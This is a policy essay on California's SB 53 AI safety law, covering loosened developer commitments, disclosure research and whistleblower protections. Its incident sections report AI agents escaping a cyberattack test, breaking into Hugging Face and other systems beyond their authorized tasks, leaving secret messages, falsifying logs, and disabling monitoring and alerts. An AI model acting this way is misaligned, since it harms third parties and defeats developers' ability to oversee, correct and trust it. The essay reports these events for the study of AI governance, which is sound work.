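|---|---|---|
| xAI (2025) | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
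| xAI (2025) | Outside experts would test its safeguards | May show outside experts unredacted documents |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as doubling the 2020–2024 pace | Research "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Named three internal councils that oversee risk | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic (2026) | Would pause on its own if its safeguards fell short | Removed the unilateral pause, with a long public explanation |

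The new wording matters because the law punishes broken promises. California's attorney general can sue xAI if it says it will notify the police immediately and doesn't, but xAI doesn't break a promise by staying silent if it has said only that it may notify them. OpenAI's framework likewise gives its leadership the final decision, "including accepting residual risks", so it would be hard to prove that accepting a risk violated the framework.

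xAI and Google DeepMind made their changes before SB 53 took effect. They could see the law coming, and their lawyers may have advised them to promise less. But the race with competitors gave them a reason to loosen their commitments with or without a law. Neither company explained the changes well enough for Stelling and colleagues to tell an improvement from a retreat. SB 53 should help with that, because it makes large developers publish a justification for any material change.

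Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in late February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect. This would be better evidence for the prediction if the law had made the commitment binding, but it may not have. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause commitment, continued as a more comprehensive voluntary policy. Other companies could also publish a modest framework to comply with the law and a more ambitious voluntary one. This option weakens the law, because companies could break most of their ambitious promises without being fined. It also means that fear of a fine needn't stop them from announcing high standards. They still couldn't use either document to mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risk.

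KQED reported that by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was warning that many developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments. This could mean that the law made promises vaguer, or that it had no effect on a trend that began earlier.

A fairer test would compare companies that have the full duties with companies that don't. Suppose the first group's average score rises from 22 to 28 percent between 2025 and 2027, and the second group's rises from 10 to 14. The best estimate of the law's effect would be the six-point gain minus the four-point gain, or two percentage points. This comparison is feasible because Stelling and colleagues kept their scoring method fixed so that others could track changes. However, the European Union's Code of Practice covers many of the same companies and began a few months earlier, so the comparison couldn't separate its effect from the law's.

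### What happened with tap water and restaurants

Other industries have had mandatory disclosure for much longer. One of the most encouraging studies is about American drinking water. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act required water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use less direct methods.

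Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that mailing customers reports of violations cut a supplier's total violations by 30 to 44 percent and its more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Few customers can switch to another water company, so the suppliers apparently changed because they expected complaints or didn't want to send thousands of neighbors a record of their failures.

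The government chose which contaminants the water reports covered and set a limit for each, so customers could see at once whether their water had failed. The reports also came in the mail. By contrast, California lets each AI developer choose the tests and thresholds in its safety framework, so a reader can't easily tell whether one company's "high" risk is worse than another's. The public has to find the results on each company's website.

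Suppliers could still game the rules. Larger systems broke the limit on coliform bacteria if more than 5 percent of their water samples in a month tested positive. Three positive samples out of 40 would break the limit, but taking 20 more clean ones would lower the share to 5 percent, which was allowed. Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found in *Sampling Out* that Massachusetts suppliers did take extra samples to stay within the limit. AI developers have much more room to do the same, since they also decide what to test for.

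Restaurant grades are a more cautionary example. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. Supporters of disclosure cited the result for years.

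In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used more data to recheck the finding that hygiene grades reduced illness, and it didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen afterward anyway. It fell just as much in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

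Anyone evaluating SB 53 could make the same mistake. AI systems caused several serious intrusions in 2026. If there are fewer in 2027, supporters may credit the law even if the drop came from companies fixing the faults that had embarrassed them.

### A disputed release

The first public test of a binding framework came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these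 safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

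The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

If a company can announce a narrower interpretation of its framework on the day it releases a model, it gets most of the benefit of changing the framework without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires. Whether that happened here depends on what the framework originally meant, which only a court could settle. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it seems never to have announced a finding.

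Outsiders could make the accusation because they could compare OpenAI's published framework with its published safety report. OpenAI was publishing both kinds of document before SB 53 existed, so the law deserves little credit for that. But it turned an argument about a company's consistency into an allegation of illegal conduct. Without an auditor or a regulator's decision, the public still doesn't know who was right.

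### A shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

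OpenAI gave up a launch because the model failed the company's own tests, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work. It's less clear that California's SB 53 affected the decision, since the state doesn't set a standard for alignment and OpenAI chose the test itself. The law could still have mattered if OpenAI feared a lawsuit for ignoring its own framework.

Judging by the timing, a public accident and a possible lawsuit probably did more to make OpenAI cautious than eight months of disclosure duties under SB 53. The law had been in force since January, but OpenAI's most visible restraint came after its models broke into another company's systems in July. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen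 the AI law it once fought*). The attorney general's office announced an investigation in September.

### A risk report that understated the risk

Anthropic published a report in August 2026 on the risks from its models. METR, an evaluation group, reviewed the report and concluded in November that it had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research.

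The speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have influenced that decision, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Companies also have a separate reason to be careful in securities filings, since investors can sue over misleading ones.

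An outside evaluator with access to internal data found a weakness that readers of the published report could hardly have found. SB 53 didn't require that access. Illinois's audits won't necessarily catch such a weakness, because a company can follow its framework and still get an estimate wrong.

The episode also shows the limits of access that depends on the company's consent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's, and METR has to stay on good enough terms with Anthropic to be invited back.

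### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion

Besides its provisions on frameworks, SB 53 is meant to ensure that the state learns when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the test and put them in an environment cut off from the internet. The models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attorney general later alleged that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said they had accessed five customer datasets.

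Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI, which had lost control of its models, said five days later that they were responsible.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A critical safety incident has to fit one of the four clauses in the law's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack. Three of them require actual harm, and harm of the right kind:

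| Clause | What happened | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury | The models entered another company's systems, and nobody was hurt | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is a listed kind of danger, but the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
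| A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed | Probably not |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide the fourth clause into three elements and point out that an incident must satisfy all of them.

The first element is deception against the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every means available to finish the task. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The state had announced its conclusion two weeks before that report.

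The second element is that the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it. The models were in a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether they would escape and attack a real company. So the event probably meets this element too.

The third is the hardest to meet, because the event must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. One could argue that it did, since AI agents had carried out a real cyberattack without human direction, and a larger attack of that kind is one of the dangers SB 53 lists. Arnold and Llerena lean toward the view that it did not. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm, they write, and an intrusion with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The law doesn't specify how much the risk has to rise or what baseline to measure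 it against.

Officials would need a detailed investigation to know whether models were deceptive or whether catastrophe had become more likely, but under this clause the developer's report is supposed to prompt that investigation. Until officials investigate, the developer decides whether its own accident must be reported.

Legislators had a broader alternative in the July 2025 version of SB 53, which did not require an increased risk of catastrophe and so, on the evidence now public, would probably have covered the intrusion. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it too. The emergency office defends the narrower definition on the grounds that the law wasn't meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. That aim is fair, but this intrusion was an escape from a leading developer's control rather than an ordinary data breach.

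European rules were broader. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, say that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act and that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about it. Kodama and Chen explain that the Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself. EU regulators therefore had a clearer right than California's to hear about an accident at a San Francisco company. But Bastians and Herbosch warn that the AI Act may not cover the next incident.

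### How officials and the public found out

More cases came to light in the following months. None of them is known to have come from a report under SB 53.

| Event | How it became known |
|---|---|
| July intrusion into Hugging Face | The victim announced it, and then OpenAI identified its models |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models | The companies announced them |
| May hijacking of a German website by AI agents | Reuters linked it to OpenAI |
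| June breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | Australia's government learned of it in September |
| More than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's tests | OpenAI acknowledged them to the attorney general's investigators, according to his complaint |

The emergency office could have received reports that nobody has made public, and its first annual summary isn't due until 2027. Large developers also send it confidential summaries about their internal use of models, which could have included warnings. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", which suggests that legislators aren't learning much from the law.

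Under a wider law, the state wouldn't have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion much sooner, because OpenAI disclosed it within days of the victim's announcement. The law would have made more difference for events that companies didn't announce. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May. If the law had required OpenAI to report that activity then, officials might have asked questions two months before the intrusion.

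The Australian case shows what can happen if a company decides when to disclose a breach. Roughly three months passed between the breach and the notice. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may not have noticed the breach for some of those three months, and a reporting deadline can't start until someone notices. SB 53 wouldn't have helped in any case, because it doesn't require developers to notify their victims, at home or abroad.

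The attorney general got further by using his general powers. Rob Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that a federal consumer-protection inquiry into OpenAI and other developers appeared to be growing at about the same time. Bonta sued on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

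If that is right, voluntary disclosure revealed at most about a third of the incidents. The company has not had a chance to defend itself in court, and the undisclosed incidents may be less serious than the published ones. But OpenAI had been unusually open for the industry, so there is little reason to think its competitors' announcements are more complete.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

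News reports describe claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law, and none under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices in general, so a violation of SB 53 could still become part of the argument. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But a court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled a large number of people. Bonta also wants two remedies that SB 53 does not provide. He wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants binding orders to change how it works.

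METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI invited to investigate, had narrower terms than the attorney general. They could study only the 18 days of activity from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. Their report still revealed a good deal about what the agents did, but it couldn't establish what the company knew and when, which matters most for enforcement.

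### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such intrusions on August 3.

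A monitoring duty would fix a weakness in SB 53. The law's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that watches its models closely has more to report than one that doesn't. Incidents are also getting harder to discover. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

However, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It would cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly count. An agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring might not, because it would have harmed no third party. Yet that might be a better warning of more serious incidents to come. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal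 controls.

Critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that the request let the company advertise how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for restraint. Calvin found it "a little funny" that a former opponent now spoke of supporting SB 53, but he welcomed the proposal because it still surprises policymakers that a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI may also have expected to need better monitoring anyway, so a legal duty would mainly add to its competitors' costs. These possible motives don't make the proposal a bad one, but the episode suggests that a company's view of what a disclosure law should cover can change very quickly after an accident. Later bills have tried to close the gap in coverage.

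Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report stolen models and losses of control even when nobody has been harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal new abilities or security failures. They also want fuller reports. The short ones that SB 53 requires would not have shown officials how hard it was for the models to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings or how long OpenAI took to notice.

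Longer and more frequent reports would mean more work for companies, so the proposal includes ways to reduce work elsewhere. A developer dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. It could combine less urgent events into a periodic report, with identifying details removed. Arnold and Llerena also want minimum requirements for risk assessments, because otherwise a company could reduce what it has to report by doing fewer or less thorough assessments.

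More reports would be of little use if the emergency office didn't share them. Some state laws limit what officials can share about a company's internal use of AI, even though the federal government is more likely to have the expertise to act on it. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues supports SB 53's general approach and says California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also calls for better ways to evaluate models, since officials need some way to check a company's account of an accident.

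## Whether protecting whistleblowers brings dangers to light

Victims, companies and journalists revealed most of the AI intrusions that became public in 2026. Supporters of whistleblower laws hope that employees who see a problem before outsiders do will also report it. AI whistleblower laws are too new for a proper test, so most of the evidence comes from financial fraud and workplace safety.

Protecting whistleblowers could lead employees to report more, officials to catch more wrongdoing as a result, and companies to do less wrong because they expect to get caught. These effects may not show up in the number of reports. Suppose staff at a company see ten serious safety violations a year and report two of them. A new law raises the share they report from 20 to 40 percent, and the company, knowing this, commits only five violations. Staff still report two a year, even though the law has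 halved the violations.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

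Employees have an advantage because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. The same should be true at an AI company, where a tester may see a dangerous result months before a model's release. But Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that became public, not those that stayed hidden or that a manager quietly stopped after an employee complained.

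Safety regulators also depend on workers to report dangers. Worker complaints prompted 19 percent of inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2006 and 2016, according to *Complaint-driven regulation* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020).

### Bans on retaliation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, gave employees of public companies more protection against being fired for reporting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it led more employees to come forward. The share of revealed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18 percent before the act to 13 percent after it. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection does little for someone whose colleagues shun them, or whose employer goes bankrupt once the fraud comes out.

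The fall is weak evidence that protection failed, though. The sample had only 27 employee whistleblowers, and auditors became much more active in the same period, with their share of cases rising from 6 to 24 percent. Suppose that of 100 revealed frauds, employees reveal 18 and auditors reveal 6. If auditors then catch 23 more that would have stayed hidden, their share rises to 24 percent and the employees' share drops to 15 percent, even though employees reveal as many frauds as before.

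Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested more directly whether the fear of losing a job keeps workers from reporting dangers. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make being fired less costly for workers. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. So the extra complaints led to better detection, at least in part. The effects were strongest at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

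This supports the basic idea behind whistleblower protection, but a legal right is less dependable than unemployment benefits, which a fired worker can collect without first winning a lawsuit against the employer. Benefits that reassure a warehouse worker would also mean little to an AI researcher with a million dollars in unvested shares.

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) provides the best evidence that a ban on retaliatory firing can reduce harm. American employers can normally fire workers for any reason, but from the 1970s on, state courts made an exception for workers who claim compensation for an injury or blow the whistle. Only California had an exception of this general kind in 1970, but 15 states had one by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because states adopted the exception at different times, Johnson and colleagues could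 compare those that had just adopted it with those that hadn't. Injury and illness rates fell by 11 to 13 percent, starting the year after adoption, and employers complied better with safety rules.

Laws that state legislatures passed to protect whistleblowers had weaker results. They seemed to reduce injuries a little, but the estimate depended on how the economists set up the analysis. The reduction was larger where employers faced larger penalties. Under the court-made exception, a fired worker could win punitive damages, which can far exceed the lost wages.

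The 11 to 13 percent figure is not a forecast of SB 53's effect, because SB 53 is a statute and California already has the court-made exception. The exception also protects both whistleblowing and injury claims, so the study can't separate the two. Still, the study suggests that legislators should pay as much attention to what retaliation costs an employer as to which reports the law covers.

Workers also need someone to enforce the ban on retaliation. In roughly the first six months of the COVID-19 pandemic, they sent OSHA 1,744 complaints of retaliation related to the virus. OSHA accepted only 348 of them, or one in five, for investigation, according to *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints* by NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights. Some of the others may have been weak or outside OSHA's powers.

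### Cash rewards

The evidence for paying whistleblowers is stronger. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Healthcare companies are more exposed to such suits because the government pays for so much healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained when they accounted for how regulated and hierarchical each industry was.

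Healthcare could still differ from other industries in some unmeasured way. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) avoids this problem by using three appeals-court rulings that made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country. It covers more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Courts bound by the rulings received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percent. That share should have fallen if bigger rewards had mainly attracted opportunists.

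Rewards also seem to deter fraud. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. In some states, employees could already earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund invested. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies already exposed to those state laws with companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank. The estimated probability of fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to the others.

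Berger and Lee couldn't observe fraud directly, so they used the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely the company is to be manipulating them. If the score is a good guide, the effect is substantial. Using a separate estimate that 11.2 percent of large public companies are committing fraud at any time, they calculated that the program keeps about 1.9 percent of such companies from doing so. They also found that the state laws deterred more fraud where whistleblowers stood to earn more.

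The AI laws rely on banning retaliation, which has a weaker record than paying whistleblowers. SB 53 bans retaliation but offers no payment, and the whistleblower bill in the Senate would do the same.

### What happens inside a company after someone speaks up

An allegation can change a company's behavior even if nobody gets a reward. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* found that after a whistleblower's allegations, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than comparable companies. The improvement lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation. The sample was 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Employees may be most likely to complain when a company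 is at its worst, so some of these companies might have improved anyway.

Whistleblowers also seem to help regulators punish fraud. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that when a whistleblower was involved, penalties were higher, guilty executives went to prison for longer and regulators began proceedings sooner. This could be partly because the worst frauds attract the most whistleblowers.

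Most employees try to raise a problem inside the company first. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal hotlines at more than 900 public companies and summarized the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher, a sizable but common difference, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. They did not have more reports to outside regulators.

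If the hotline caused the difference, a company that would otherwise pay $30 million in settlements over three years would save about $6 million. SB 53's requirement for an anonymous internal channel would then benefit developers as well as burden them, which is what a Pareto improvement needs. But companies with busy hotlines were also older and more profitable, so good management may explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems. NAVEX's *Research* puts the total at more than 1.2 million reports and describes the findings enthusiastically.

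Stubben and Welch found that companies with signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less, so a low number of reports is not necessarily good news. An AI developer that receives no reports in a year may be very safe, or its staff may have decided that reporting is pointless.

### What protection costs

Employers worry most about unfounded claims. Studies of cash rewards, which should create the greatest temptation to invent claims, found little sign of them. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. Dey and colleagues found no drop in the share of whistleblowers who told their employer before they sued. Both results are weak evidence about a law that protects warnings of future danger, because such a warning is harder to dismiss than a false claim about an invoice.

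Lee and Qin, at the University of Melbourne, found that companies facing allegations to regulators paid higher audit fees whether or not the allegations had substance. *Whistle-Blowing*, a study of public allegations of financial misconduct, reports that the accused companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.8 percent relative to the market over five days, and by 7.3 percent if the allegation was about manipulated earnings. If the allegation is true, though, most of that loss comes from the misconduct, and investors are better off knowing about it.

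These studies didn't measure leaked secrets, which matter more to an AI developer than to a hospital chain. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says executives fear giving staff free rein to release trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. The False Claims Act offers one way to reduce that risk. A whistleblower's lawsuit stays under seal while the Justice Department investigates, so competitors can't read it and even the accused company may not know about it.

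Protection could also harm trust within a company. Staff may cooperate less with a colleague who has reported someone, and if reports are anonymous, they may become wary of everyone. In an AI lab, this loss of trust could itself be dangerous, because researchers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect a colleague to report every one.

Whistleblower protections could help or hurt innovation. Johnson and colleagues cite a theory that employees hold back effort if they fear their employer will fire them, or threaten to, so that it can keep more of the profit from their inventions. If the theory is right, limits on unfair dismissal would encourage innovation. But the theory is about job security in general, and an AI company might lose more from a leaked training method than it gained from staff who felt more secure.

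Much of the cost falls on the whistleblowers. In the False Claims Act cases, more than a third said their employer had fired them, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar coworkers and estimated that the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower one, five and ten years later, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They inferred income from the neighborhoods where people lived, so the figures are approximate. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a summary of the research, adds that most of the loss fell on rank-and-file employees, while managers seemed to lose little.

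The average whistleblower in these cases could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the larger loss. An AI employee who suffers the same loss in California has to recover it in court.

A law with all these costs can still be worthwhile if it occasionally reveals something important. Suppose whistleblower protection leads to two unfounded disputes a year, each costing AI companies $2 million, and that a valid warning lets a developer remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster. The warning is worth $50 million, so the law pays for itself if it prompts one such warning every 12 years that would not have come otherwise. It would still fail the Pareto test, because the companies in the disputes would be worse off.

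### Whether AI staff know and trust their channels

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, interviewed current and former staff and contractors at the leading companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share didn't know about or understand their employer's whistleblowing system, but gives no percentage. One survey respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers at one company would automatically find out if someone took the training on how to report a concern.

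People who talk to a whistleblower charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues, so we can't tell from these accounts how common the problem is. It also exists outside AI. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees in general are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programs or unsure that regulators will investigate. AI staff in California may be better informed now than when AIWI spoke to them, because SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights.

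A larger survey may give firmer answers. AIWI and Coventry University designed one for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with questions about what stops people from speaking up. It was still collecting responses in June 2026.

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has published its policy. The table draws on AIWI's ratings, Transformer's reporting, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and company answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

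| Company | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public since October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Partly public since December 2025 |
| xAI | Said in 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral | Disclose that a policy exists; AIWI rates it as not public |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek | The Future of Life Institute urges them to establish and publicize one |

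Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is why AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial. An employee worried about something else would have to rely on internal documents that outsiders can't read.

A published policy may still be poor. Transformer criticized OpenAI's policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI has updated its policy at least once following concerns, so some of this criticism may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute thought the quality of Meta's policy was reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer describes how Meta used an arbitration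 clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, from promoting her book about the company.

None of the six companies that AIWI rates publishes what happens to reports, such as how many it received, how many it acted on and how many of the people who made them later left the company. Outsiders could learn more about a reporting channel from these numbers than from the company's policy, and publishing them would reveal no trade secrets if the company combined enough cases.

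Staff can also report concerns to officials. In November 2025, the EU launched a tool for reporting concerns about AI securely, and these reports can reach the AI Office. The number of AI staff who use it, and the number of their reports that lead to an inquiry, would be early evidence of whether staff trust an official channel more than their employer's.

### Cases since 2024

AI employees who speak up seem to do so mostly through journalists and anonymously. AIWI has collected 16 such cases between March 2025 and February 2026 involving insiders at AI and technology companies. Six were about OpenAI and five about xAI. In April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its leading models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former workers at xAI said its Grok model had produced child sexual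 abuse material when users asked for it.

AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side. It also chose its 16 anonymous cases and six named ones from more than 70, so these cases can't show how often speaking up works. All six named cases led to some change at the company, but AIWI may have been less likely to choose cases that changed nothing.

The anonymous cases show that important information can come out without help from SB 53, which doesn't protect disclosures to the press. They also suggest that many insiders distrust official channels, don't know about them, or have concerns that no official channel covers. The law may still be useful, since a report to the attorney general would normally stay out of the news.

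Anonymity is also getting harder to keep. According to AIWI, it emerged in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and find out which employees had seen the information. Companies have a legitimate reason to look for people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool could identify someone who gave a regulator a warning that later became public.

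The best-known dismissal dispute since SB 53 took effect involves Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, whom the company fired in January 2026. She had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI maintains that she discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies discriminating against anyone, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* reports that her firing was not due to any issues she might have raised.

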